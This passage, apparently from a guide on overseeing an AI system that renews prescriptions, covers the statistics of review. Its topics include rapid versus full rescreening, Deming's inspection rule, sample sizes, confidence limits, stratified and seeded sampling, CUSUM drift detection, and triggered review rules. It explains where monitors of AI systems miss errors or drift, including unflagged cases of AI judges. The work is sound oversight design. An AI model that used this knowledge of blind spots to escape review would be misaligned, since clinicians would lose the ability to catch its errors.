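Full rescreening was more sensitive per slide than rapid review. The same ratios imply that rapid review caught a little under half of the abnormalities that full rescreening of every negative smear would have found, and nearly 80% of the high-grade lesions. At the clinic, the quick look catches 37.5% of what careful review catches. If full review covers only a tenth of the slides, a brief look at all of them finds more as long as it catches over 10% of what full review of them all would catch.

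Different laboratories supplied the two sets of data at different times, so the comparison is indirect. Schenck concludes that rapid review is also more cost-effective, but that depends on the time per slide. At 60 seconds per slide, reviewing every slide takes about twice as long as rescreening a tenth of them at the fastest pace the US rule allows. Rapid review would therefore find a little over twice as many abnormal smears per hour as rescreening, and almost four times as many high-grade ones.

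A quick look also raises false alarms. Rapid reviewers correctly passed about 97% of the negative slides, but only about 9% of the slides they flagged were abnormal. If the clinician raised false alarms at the same rate, she would flag about 55 correct renewals a month along with 6 wrong ones, and reading all 61 carefully would take another five hours. If that time had to come out of her 1,000 minutes, she could glance at only about 1,530 renewals. Provided the careful reading confirmed every error she flagged, she would then catch 4.6, still almost three times as many as she would by reading a sample carefully.

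*Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Arbyn, Schenck and colleagues, 2002) pooled six studies of rapid prescreening, in which someone looks quickly at every smear before the full reading. The full reading then shows what the quick look missed. The quick look caught 64.9% of all abnormalities (95% confidence interval 51% to 79%) and 85.7% of high-grade lesions or worse. Detection rose with the time spent on each slide and fell with workload. About 2.8% of the abnormal smears were found only in the quick look.

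Those detection rates probably overstate what a second check of negatives would catch. Before the full reading, the pile includes obvious abnormalities, but afterwards the only abnormal smears left are those a trained person missed. A quick look may also suit smears better than renewals. The most dangerous changes in a smear are the easiest to see, whereas the clinic's most dangerous error is in a part of the chart that a quick reviewer never opens.

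Reviewing each slide for only a minute can make the first screeners seem more accurate than they are, because the reviewers also miss abnormal smears. British performance standards used this rapid review to estimate what share of abnormal smears the first screener had caught. Suppose a laboratory's screeners catch 90 of 100 abnormal smears, and rapid review finds 5 of the 10 they missed. The laboratory knows of only 95 abnormal smears, so it calculates that its screeners caught about 95% of them, when they actually caught 90%. The clinic would have the same problem if it checked every decision quickly, and it would estimate the system's error rate more accurately by reviewing a sample carefully.

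The US sample makes more sense as a way to measure screeners' performance than as a way to correct their errors. Supervisors use the results to set each screener's workload limit, and the laboratory must compare each screener's reviewed cases with the laboratory's overall statistics. This shows the laboratory which screeners need closer supervision or fewer slides, even though 90 per cent of the negatives may get no second look.

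Technology later reduced the number of slides that people had to examine. In October 2012, Wales began using software that analyses images of the slides. Staff had to manually check only about 20% of the samples it classified as negative before the laboratory reported them. Tests for high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), the underlying cause of cervical cancer, brought a bigger change. Laboratories now test for the virus first and examine the cells only if they find it. Wales made this switch in September 2018, and England completed it in December 2019. In 2018/19, examinations of cells made up only 37.5% of all screening tests in Wales, and the country's four remaining laboratories became one.

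*Cervical screening*, the guidance for English laboratories updated in 2025, explains that the virus test has a lower false negative rate than examining cells, so women who test negative can safely wait longer for their next screening. Castanon expected that rapid review might become obsolete as the work shrank. It has not disappeared everywhere, since the code of practice from BAC, the British professional association for this field, has a section on rapid re-screening and also covers HPV testing. But the better first test reduced both errors and the amount of reading, which dividing the reviewers' time differently could not have done. Similarly, a clinic that finds the same kidney test missing in renewal after renewal would do better to have the system look up the test than to argue over how long its clinician should spend on each chart.

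### When a review is worth its cost

A clinic that can buy more of a clinician's time also has to ask how much is worth buying. Write L for the average loss from an escaped error and k for the cost of one review. An unread decision costs e × L on average, and a reviewed one costs k + e × (1 − d) × L. The difference gives the rule: a review pays if

e × d × L > k

If five minutes of the clinician's time costs $10, careful review pays when L is above $10 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $1,250. This is the cost of the 125 careful reviews it takes to catch one error.

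The clinic can also take a quick look at each renewal for $1, which is worth it when L is above 1 / (0.01 × 0.3), or about $333. Replacing the quick look with a careful one costs $9 more and raises the detection rate by 50 percentage points, so it is worth it only when L is above 9 / (0.01 × 0.5), or $1,800. If the average loss is $1,500, careful review of every renewal costs less overall than no review, but a quick look at every renewal costs the least.

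The next table adds the cost of a month's reviews to the losses from escaped errors.

| Arrangement | L = $200 | L = $1,250 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $4,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Careful review of 10% | $5,680 | $25,000 | $94,000 |
| Quick review of all | $4,800 | $19,500 | $72,000 |
| Careful review of all | $20,800 | $25,000 | $40,000 |

The careful 10% sample is never the cheapest option. It and the quick look both cost $2,000 in the clinician's time, but the quick look catches more errors, so its total cost is lower at every loss. At a loss of $200 the clinic should read nothing, and at $5,000 it should read everything carefully.

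### Deming's all-or-none rule

The sample's poor showing does not depend on these particular figures. For a given kind of review, the monthly cost at coverage c is

N × [e × L + c × (k − e × d × L)]

Coverage only multiplies the last bracket. If a review costs more than it saves, that bracket is positive and each additional review raises the total; if it saves more than it costs, each one lowers the total. The total is therefore lowest at either 0% or 100% coverage, unless a review costs exactly what it saves, in which case coverage makes no difference.

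In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming devoted a chapter to the factory inspection plan with the lowest average cost. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), an SPC for Excel newsletter, explains his rule for parts that a manufacturer buys. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of defective parts is below that ratio, the manufacturer inspects none of them, and if the share is above it, the manufacturer inspects them all. The rule assumes that an inspector catches every bad part. For a reviewer who misses some errors, the ratio has to be divided by the share of errors the reviewer catches.

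One of his examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, and the company was losing almost $0.30 on each circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or pay $500 to correct a mistake later. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, above the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked them all, even though its error rate was far lower than the clinic's.

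The rule seems to conflict with acceptance sampling, in which factory inspectors test part of a batch and then decide whether to inspect the rest. Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, reports that Deming denounced this practice as a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products. His objection holds when the error rate is stable and known. Suppose each renewal independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the clinician finds five errors in a sample of 200, where the average would be two. The extra errors are due to chance. The other 1,800 renewals still contain 18 errors on average, just as they would if she had found none, so the sample gives her no reason to treat them differently.

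Even so, SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" does not mean never looking at the parts, because the company must inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable. These inspections may cost more than the errors they stop, but without them the company could not know which side of the break-even point it was on. So when full review isn't worth its cost, the reason to review a sample is what the clinic learns from it.

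### Where the assumptions fail

Deming's condition is that the process is in "statistical control", meaning its results vary only at random around a steady level. Manufacturers test this with a control chart, which plots results over time against limits calculated from the process's own output. A point outside the limits is a sign that something specific has gone wrong. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming wrote that a manufacturer whose processes are not in control cannot rationally predict its product or costs. He also said that manufacturing processes are not naturally in control and that people bring them into control by removing the causes of trouble one by one.

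An AI system may lose that stability overnight, for example when the vendor updates the model or the clinic takes on a different group of patients. Suppose the error rate has fallen to 0.1% and the average loss is $2,500. The cheapest course is then to read nothing. If an update raises the error rate to 3%, the clinic will lose $150,000 a month to errors, while careful full review would bring the total cost down to $50,000. Every month in which nobody notices wastes $100,000, enough to pay for a careful sample of 200 for more than four years. Before the update, the clinician would have found an error in that sample about once every six months. Afterwards she would find about five a month. (How precisely a sample can estimate an error rate is the subject of the next section.)

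The factory's acceptance sampling also makes sense when quality drifts. If some batches are worse than others, a bad sample is evidence about the rest of its batch, so inspecting the remainder can be worthwhile.

Stability can also take a long time to achieve. In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, applied Deming's criterion to several factory cases. Full inspection had saved money in the cases where the criterion called for it. Deming wanted manufacturers to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of these cases they had still not managed this after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A clinic that starts with full review should not assume it will be able to stop.

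The rule also treats all decisions as if they had the same error rate and the same loss, which they rarely do. Suppose the clinic's one serious error costs $50,000 and each of the other 19 costs $200. The average is $2,690, which is high enough to justify reviewing everything carefully, for a total cost of about $30,800 a month. But if the serious error always occurs among 100 renewals of blood thinners, together with one ordinary error, the clinic could read those 100 carefully and leave the other 1,900 unread, for a total of about $14,600. The clinician would need 8 hours instead of 167. Overall coverage would be 5%, but the clinic would still follow the all-or-none rule within each group.

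Deming's figures from a trucking company show how unevenly mistakes can be distributed among workers. In one year, 7 of its 150 drivers made 112 of the 617 recorded mistakes, or 16 each. Another 102 drivers made fewer than two each. Checking every shipment might be worthwhile for the first group and wasteful for the second. Deming warned against blaming the seven before looking at their working conditions, and they turned out to have difficult routes or unusually high mileage. If the mileage explains their mistakes, they may have made no more errors per shipment than anyone else, in which case the company would have no reason to check them more often.

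The rule assumes that the number of errors caught rises in proportion to the number of decisions reviewed, which isn't true if a reviewer's detection rate depends on her workload. Arbyn and colleagues found such an effect in rapid prescreening. Suppose the clinician catches 80% of errors when she reads 1,000 renewals a month but only 40% when she reads all 2,000. With 10 errors per 1,000 renewals, she catches 8 either way, so reading the second thousand gains nothing. Half coverage would then be better than full coverage even if every error were very costly. The clinic could make the rule apply again by giving the second thousand to another reviewer at the same cost per reading. US laboratories must do something similar when their slides exceed their screeners' limits, since they can't ask the same people to read faster. Deming also applied the test of statistical control to inspection, because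 he regarded measurement as a process with its own output. If a reviewer's detection rate swings from week to week, the clinic can't calculate what her reviews are worth.

The loss L is the hardest quantity to supply. SPC for Excel assumes that the company tests the finished product before it leaves the factory, and that any product with a defective part fails the test. The television maker can therefore supply L easily, because it eventually finds every bad circuit and knows the repair bill. The clinic has no such test. A pharmacist may stop some of its wrong renewals, but others reach patients, and the clinic may never hear of the harm.

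Some losses also have no agreed price. Deming wrote that "no dollar-value" could express a customer's unhappiness over a defective item and the loss of future business. The harm from a stroke is much harder to price. Deming thought cost-benefit analysis useful but seriously limited, and surmised that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or would still be studying the matter.

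The clinic can partly avoid this problem by working backwards from the break-even figure. If only the serious error does any harm, and careful review catches it as reliably as the others, an average loss of $1,250 over 20 errors means a loss of $25,000 from the serious one. The clinic doesn't need an exact price for a stroke to agree that it is worse than losing $25,000, so careful full review is better than none. A clinic that reviews nothing is acting as if preventing that stroke were worth less than $25,000. The patient bears most of the harm while the clinic pays for the review, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will review too little.

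## What a sample can show and what it misses

If the clinician reads 200 randomly chosen renewals, she can estimate how many of the other 1,800 are wrong, but she can't tell which ones.

### The chance of finding an error

If a share e of all decisions is wrong, a decision picked at random is correct with probability 1 − e, and a sample of n decisions is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Therefore

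chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − (1 − e)^n

For the clinic, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The clinician recognises only 80% of the errors she reads, so e × d replaces e, and her chance of finding at least one falls to 80%. In about one month in five, she will read 200 renewals and report no errors, although the system made 20 that month.

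The one serious error has a 10% chance of being in the sample and an 8% chance of being caught. She has a 37% chance of catching none of the year's twelve serious errors, and her reports for that year would then look just like those for a system that never made one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses the same formula to plan its audits, which test whether researchers understand the work AI has done for them. The first three rows of the table show its figures for how many random audits are needed. The last two apply the formula to the clinic, assuming the clinician misses nothing.

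| Share that is wrong | 50% chance of at least one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% (all wrong renewals) | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.05% (serious errors) | 1,386 | 4,605 | 9,209 |

If the clinic samples 200 readings a month, it would need 23 months for a 90% chance of having even one serious error in its samples. For rare failures, *Comprehension Audits* advises auditors to look for signs of risk as well, which the next section covers.

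### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the clinician finds nothing wrong in 200 renewals. The true error rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a result unlikely. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05. The solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for trials where no patient suffers the side effect in question, is

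upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 200 the limit is 1.49%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small e, the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

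A clean month therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. At that rate the clinic would have 30 wrong renewals a month, and it actually has 20. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the error rate were exactly 1.5%, the sample would still be clean about one month in twenty.

When someone reports that no harm occurred, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied, so the clinic has to divide the limit by the detection rate to account for thoroughness. For careful reading, this adjustment raises the limit from 1.5% to 1.9%, or 37 wrong renewals a month. If she spent only 30 seconds on each of the 200 and caught 30% of the errors, the limit would be 5%, or almost 100 wrong renewals a month.

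The adjustment can be large. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in notes that AI systems draft from consultations, cites a software vendor's preprint in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians noticed only about a quarter of the faulty notes. Some of its findings may have been false alarms, which would mean the clinicians noticed a larger share. But an auditor who had only the clinicians' figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

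### When the sample contains errors

If the clinician does find errors, the same reasoning gives an exact binomial upper limit, which is the error rate at which a sample would contain that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For x errors in n readings, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x).

| Errors caught in 200 | Rate among those read | Upper limit | Upper limit at 80% detection | Wrong renewals a month at that limit |
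|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.49% | 1.9% | 37 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.35% | 2.9% | 59 |
| 2 | 1% | 3.11% | 3.9% | 78 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.18% | 6.5% | 130 |

For two errors in 200 readings, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, before allowing for missed errors. An ordinary month is thus compatible with a system that makes errors about an eighth as often as the clinic's, or more than three times as often. After a year of 2,400 readings, of which she would have found about 19 wrong, the interval narrows to roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, allowing for missed errors. But this interval is for the year's average, which may hide a higher error rate in one season.

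The width of the interval matters when the clinic has to make a decision. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know how often its clinicians and a language model make the same mistake. In 1,000 audited cases, both are wrong in 1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. If their errors were independent, they would coincide in 0.71% of cases, and the hospital has decided in advance not to go ahead if the true rate is more than 1.2 times that, or about 0.85%. The whole interval is above this threshold, so the hospital does not go ahead. If the interval had included the threshold, the audit would have been too small to decide, and the hospital would have had to check more cases or restrict the system.

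If the clinic's threshold were an error rate of 2%, two errors in 200 readings would not show whether the system met it. Six errors in 600 would bring the upper limit just below 2%, provided the clinician had missed none, so even a system well below the threshold needs about three months of samples to show that it meets it. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in its rule for letting an AI agent's decisions through without review, which relies on the lower confidence limit instead of the measured figure alone. According to the paper, such a test on past cases cannot replace monitoring after launch, and hospitals can't simply adopt one another's thresholds.

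### The number reviewed matters more than the percentage

The percentage of decisions reviewed is, by itself, a poor guide to how much the reviewers have learned, although samples are often described that way, as in "We review 10%."

| | 10% of 200 | 10% of 2,000 | 10% of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions read | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one error, if 1% are wrong | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
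| A clean sample puts the error rate below | 14% | 1.5% | 0.015% |

A sample's error rate is uncertain because chance determines which renewals are drawn, and this uncertainty shrinks as more are drawn. The size of the list hardly matters. With a true error rate of 1%, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true one) is 0.70 percentage points when the clinician reads 200 renewals out of 200,000. It is 0.67 points when she reads 200 out of 2,000, which is a hundred times the share of the list.

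The percentage sampled does determine how many errors a clean sample can miss. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any given error and about a 5% chance (0.9^28) of missing all of 28 errors. A clean sample is therefore compatible with up to 28 errors, whether the list has 2,000 decisions or 200,000. In the larger list, 28 errors is only 0.014% of decisions. In a list of 200, the figure is 26 errors, or 13% of decisions.

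A clinic with 200 renewals a month that copies a large hospital's 10% rule will review only 20 of them and learn almost nothing about its error rate. The hospital would spend 1,667 hours a month on 20,000 careful readings, though 2,000 would give its error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The extra readings would still correct more errors, since the share of errors corrected depends on the percentage of decisions reviewed. It is better for the clinic to base its sample size on the error rate it needs to rule out. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to the evidence that makers of such devices should collect, asks that a surveillance plan state minimum sample sizes, the patient groups of interest and how often someone will look at the results.

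### Small groups need their own samples

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 2,000 renewals are for patients with kidney disease, and 10 of the 20 errors are among them. Their error rate is 10%, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.5%. A random sample of 200 will contain about ten of these patients' renewals. There is a 35% chance that all ten are correct, and if they are, the clinic can conclude only that the group's error rate is below 26%. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is a poor approximation for samples smaller than about 30.)

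Changes in the group's error rate are also hard to see in the overall rate. If the error rate for kidney patients doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.5%, and the average sample would contain three errors instead of two. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that results for vulnerable groups can worsen while overall results stay stable, and calls for monitoring groups separately.

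The clinic can do this without any extra reading if it divides the list into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. The clinician could read the renewals of all 100 kidney patients and a random 100 of the other 1,900. If she missed nothing, she would find 10 errors in the first group and on average about half an error in the second. Dividing the total by 200 would give an error rate of 5.3%, about five times too high, because kidney patients make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the list. Each renewal must therefore be weighted by the number it represents, which is 1 for a kidney patient and 19 for anyone else. The weighted average is 1%, the correct rate. With these figures, the estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 200, and the clinic also knows exactly how the system did for its kidney patients.

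*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this method to check a language model that removes signs of race from documents before prosecutors decide on charges. The researchers aimed to review 80 of 2,081 short documents but only 20 of 2,798 long ones, a sampling rate more than five times as high for the short ones. They then corrected for the difference, which they could do only because the sampling probabilities were on record.

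A minimum number per group helps only if it is large enough. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) had two oncologists check a scoring program on 225 questions, because checking all 2,005 would have taken each of them about 67 hours. One part of the sample covered six types of question roughly in proportion to how common they were, with 77 questions from the most common type and 3 from the rarest. If the program had scored all three of the rarest type correctly, its error rate on that type could still have been as high as 63%.

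The clinic can't give every group its own sample. Twenty groups with 200 readings each would take 4,000 readings a month, twice the number of renewals it has. It would do better to choose a few groups in advance, such as those for which an error would do the most harm or the system probably lacks information.

### Every tenth renewal or a random tenth

Reading every tenth renewal is easier to organise than choosing renewals at random. If the clinic picks the starting point at random from the first ten, each renewal has a one-in-ten chance of selection, as in a random sample. The two methods are equivalent when the order of the list is unrelated to which renewals are wrong.

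Sampling at a fixed interval can work better than picking at random if the list is in a useful order. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of the steps by which clinical AI systems reach their decisions, sorts the events within each stratum by patient case and then picks them at a fixed interval from a random start. Events from the same hospital admission are next to each other on the list, so the sample rarely includes two of them. If the clinic sorted its renewals by drug and took every tenth, each drug would make up about the same share of the sample as it does of all renewals.

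Reading every tenth renewal can mislead if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. For example, the clinic might serve ten practices, and its system might take one renewal from each in turn, so that every tenth renewal comes from the same practice. If all 20 errors come from a single practice whose blood tests never reach the system, the clinician will see either all 20 or none. Nine of the ten possible starting points give a sample with no errors, and the other gives a sample with an error rate of 10%. The average over all ten is still 1%, but she sees only one of these samples. A random sample of 200 would have had an 88% chance of including at least one error. If the clinic also uses the same starting point every month, it may never read a renewal from the faulty practice.

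Confidence limits are calculated as if the sample were drawn at random, so they don't account for a sample that lines up with a pattern in the list. A random sample avoids this problem however the errors cluster, because its selection doesn't depend on the order of the list.

Another weakness of fixed intervals is that people can predict them. If staff know that the clinician reads renewals 10, 20 and 30, they may prepare those charts more carefully or move a doubtful request one place down the queue, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. If the extra care halved the error rate among the renewals she reads, the sample would give an estimate of 0.5% while the rate among the unread ones stayed at 1%.

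### Drawing a sample that someone can check

"We chose them at random" is hard to verify afterwards unless the clinic has kept what is needed to repeat the draw. For a retrospective review, the steps are these:

1. At the end of the month, staff number every renewal the system decided, including those it refused, and save the list. Any renewal left off it has no chance of selection.
2. They obtain a seed, a number that determines everything a random-number program will produce. It should come from a source that nobody at the clinic controls, such as the first public lottery draw after the list is closed.
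3. A named version of the program uses the seed to shuffle the list, and the clinician reads the first 200.
4. Staff save the seed, the program and the selected numbers with the list. Anyone who repeats the draw must get the same 200.
5. If a chart is missing or illegible, the clinician reports that renewal as unread and does not replace it with an easier one, because a renewal with an incomplete chart may be more likely to be wrong.

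The outside source in step 2 stops people from choosing a seed that hides a bad decision. Nine seeds out of ten leave any particular renewal out of the sample, so without that source, someone whose first seed selected the bad decision could just try another. *A collective capability boundary* fixed and published its seed, and *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* stores its lists, seeds and selections with its code. Others can repeat both draws, but a published seed alone doesn't prove that it was the first one tried.

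If review has to happen before release, the clinic can't wait until the end of the month to draw the sample. It could deposit a secret seed with an outsider on the first day and have the program give each renewal a one-in-ten chance of selection as it arrives. The sample size would then vary between about 174 and 226 in most months. The study of race-blind charging selected documents this way and ended up with 103, having aimed for 100.

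### How long a change goes unnoticed

A sample shows how the system performed when the sample was taken, and the system may be different a month later. Even so, only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, according to a national survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a surveillance plan for just 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that monitoring should use proper statistical tests that need few expert-checked cases, with separate tests for changes in the data and for a decline in performance.

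When an AI system works without a human reader, a sample may be the only regular way to find its errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists no longer read the X-rays an AI calls normal, hospitals lose their usual audits of disagreements between readers. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays, because hospitals report too few device errors for anyone to rely on those reports.

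Suppose an update doubles the clinic's error rate from 1% to 2%. The clinician will then catch an average of 3.2 errors a month instead of 1.6. But even without the change, she would catch three or more in about one month out of five, so the clinic can't investigate every time that happens. If it investigates only when she catches at least five, it will have a false alarm about once every three and a half years. The clinic will then take four and a half months on average to notice the doubling, with almost a one-in-four chance of taking more than six. Until it does, about 18 more wrong renewals will go uncaught each month than before the update.

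That rule throws away information, because four errors in each of three successive months would never trigger it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, give the formulas. Let p be the normal error rate and R the increase in the odds that the clinic wants to detect. At low error rates, doubling the odds is practically the same as doubling the rate. After each reading the score changes as follows:

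- correct decision: subtract ln(1 + p(R − 1))
- wrong decision: add ln R − ln(1 + p(R − 1))

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. With p = 1% and R = 2, a correct renewal subtracts about 0.01 and a wrong one adds about 0.68. The alarm goes off when the score passes 3.5. Eight errors within 200 readings are enough to trigger it, and so are 15 within 690, even if no single month in that longer run looks alarming.

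Neuburger and colleagues compared the CUSUM with a p-chart, an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart and a g-chart. The p-chart plotted the error rate separately for each block of 200 cases, and the EWMA chart gave recent cases more weight than old ones. The g-chart could not detect increases at the settings they used. The researchers set all the charts to produce a false alarm about once in 14,400 cases when the true rate was 1%.

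| Average number of cases before the alarm | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| Error rate rises from 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 |

At 200 readings a month, a CUSUM would detect the doubling after 750 readings, or a little under four months, with a false alarm every six years. The clinician catches only 80% of the errors, so her counts build up more slowly and nearly five months is more realistic. A clinic that reads 20 a month would take over three years to reach 750 readings, and a hospital that reads 20,000 a month would take about a day.

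Other charts sometimes perform better than the CUSUM. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* reports that an EWMA chart gave feedback significantly earlier than a CUSUM in simulations, and describes the EWMA chart as easier to read. A clinic should therefore simulate both charts with its own error rate and sample size before choosing one. Either chart would be better than comparing this month's figure with last month's by eye.

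Lowering a chart's alarm limit speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied the method to a year of births at a hospital in Bristol to look for a rise in the share of babies with low Apgar scores, a measure of their condition just after birth. For first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.6%. With the limit at 1, the chart would detect a 50% increase in the odds of a low score after 710 births on average and give a false alarm after 1,730. Raising the limit to 1.5 raised these figures to 1,300 and 4,420. The charts for first-time and other mothers gave four alarms for an increase that year, when chance alone would have produced about two. The overall rate was higher than before, at 0.67% against 0.44%, but any one of those alarms was weak evidence. Sibanda and Sibanda also warn that splitting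 patients into groups makes small changes harder to detect and causes more false alarms.

A higher alarm limit can sometimes prevent many false alarms while missing few additional shifts. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing how clinical risk models treat different groups of patients, ran a CUSUM 48 times on data with an artificial shift. Doubling the limit reduced false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts from 41 to 38. Even the most sensitive setting missed seven of the 48 shifts, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

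*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It considers a developer who releases changes based on offline tests and audits a random share of them against real outcomes. The statistical guarantees hold for any audit rate above zero, and the rate mainly determines how quickly the developer notices that the tests are no longer reliable. In one simulation, auditing 40% of releases detected the problem in 96% of runs. With many releases, a much lower rate would produce enough audited cases. The best rate depends on how much earlier detection is worth, which the paper leaves open.

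*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI "judges", models that grade the output of other clinical AI systems. It recommends that clinicians review a random sample of the cases a judge has not flagged, without seeing the judge's verdict, and proposes using a CUSUM to track how often they disagree with it. It also recommends that anyone who relies on a judge report the size and frequency of the audits, how common failures are, and which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. The clinic's report might read: "We review 200 random renewals a month, expect 1% to be wrong, and would need about five months to notice if that doubled."

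As Abou Mrad and colleagues note, an increase in disagreement may come from the clinical system, the judge or a different mix of patients. The clinician's reading can also change. If the error rate doubled to 2% while her detection rate fell from 80% to 40% because she was rushed, she would still catch 1.6 errors a month and the chart would stay flat, but undetected errors would rise from about 18 to 38 a month. Only a separate measurement of her detection rate, such as one using seeded cases, would reveal the drop.

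## Choosing which decisions a person sees, and when

Triggered review can catch several times as many errors as a random sample in the same time, but only if its rule picks out the renewals that are wrong. Each kind of rule catches some errors and misses others.

### What each kind of rule finds

A confidence rule sends the clinician every renewal for which the system's confidence score falls below a threshold. The rule is good at finding ambiguous cases, such as a chart that lists two different doses of the same drug, but it misses errors with high scores. The blood thinner renewed at the old dose may well be one of these errors, because the renewal looks routine if the latest kidney test never reached the system.

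A harm rule selects renewals by how much harm an error could do, whatever their score. If the clinician reads every blood thinner renewal, she sees the dangerous one even if its score is high. The drawback is that most of the renewals she reads are correct. The rule also misses harm that nobody anticipated, such as when an ordinary painkiller is renewed for a patient who has since started a drug that interacts with it.

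One way to choose which decisions a professional reviews before they take effect is by how hard they are to undo. An injection that lasts three months is harder to undo than a month's supply of tablets, even if an error in either would be equally dangerous. Under this rule, the professional reviews the injection first, because a later review would come too late, and the tablets go ahead without prior review. This makes sense only if somebody later catches the errors in the reversible decisions, since a wrong dose that nobody notices does harm for as long as the clinic keeps renewing it.

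Some organisations review refusals but not approvals, and the law sometimes requires this. For insurance claims, reviewing refusals catches the errors that leave patients without treatment or with a bill. For prescriptions, the worst errors can be among the approvals, which nobody reviews. A patient who doesn't get her tablets will probably ask why, but one who gets the wrong dose may not realise it.

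A missing-data rule holds a renewal when the chart lacks something the decision needs, such as a kidney test from the past year. It would hold the blood thinner renewal if nobody had done the test, but not if the patient's kidneys had failed since a normal result ten months ago.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a review. They may know things that are not in the chart, such as that the patient stopped taking the drug in March, and they tend to notice changes, such as a doubled dose. But a renewal at the old dose looks exactly like last month's and gives them no reason to ask. (Utah's pilots also escalate some requests to a clinician.)

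Combining rules helps if they find different errors. Two rules that each select half of the wrong renewals would together select 75% of them if their selections were independent, but only 50% if both selected the same ones. Ballerini (2026), in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, proposes weighing the impact of an error, the system's uncertainty and how easily a reviewer can understand the output, and requiring review when the combination passes a threshold. In her hypothetical example, a system sorts reports of side effects in a clinical trial. It processes clear, minor reports with little oversight and sends an ambiguous report of a possibly serious reaction to a medical expert.

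That example is easy because high impact and high uncertainty coincide. The blood thinner renewal has high impact but, by the system's score, hardly any uncertainty. If the clinic averages the two, the low uncertainty can offset the high impact, and nobody reads the renewal. For its most dangerous drugs, the clinic should apply the harm rule alone.

### Laboratory results released by rule

Hospital laboratories have long released some results that no person has read, a practice called autoverification. Software checks each result against a set of rules. Results that break no rules go to the patient's record, and a technologist looks at the rest. Most of these rules are fixed limits rather than AI, but like the clinic's triggers, they determine which cases a person sees.

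Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe the rules at a large Beijing hospital. The laboratory measures thyroid hormones and TSH, the hormone with which the pituitary gland stimulates the thyroid. The software holds a result in any of these cases:

1. The laboratory's routine quality checks on the analyser are failing. The software then holds every patient's results.
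2. The analyser reports a problem with the sample, such as a clot, a bubble or too little blood.
3. The value is outside a set range. The laboratory began with the range that contained 99% of its past results, which for TSH was 0.151 to 8.456 units.
4. The value has changed too much since the patient's last test, if that was within 60 days.
5. The results contradict one another. High thyroid hormones normally push TSH down, for example, so some combinations suggest interference with the test or a rare disease.

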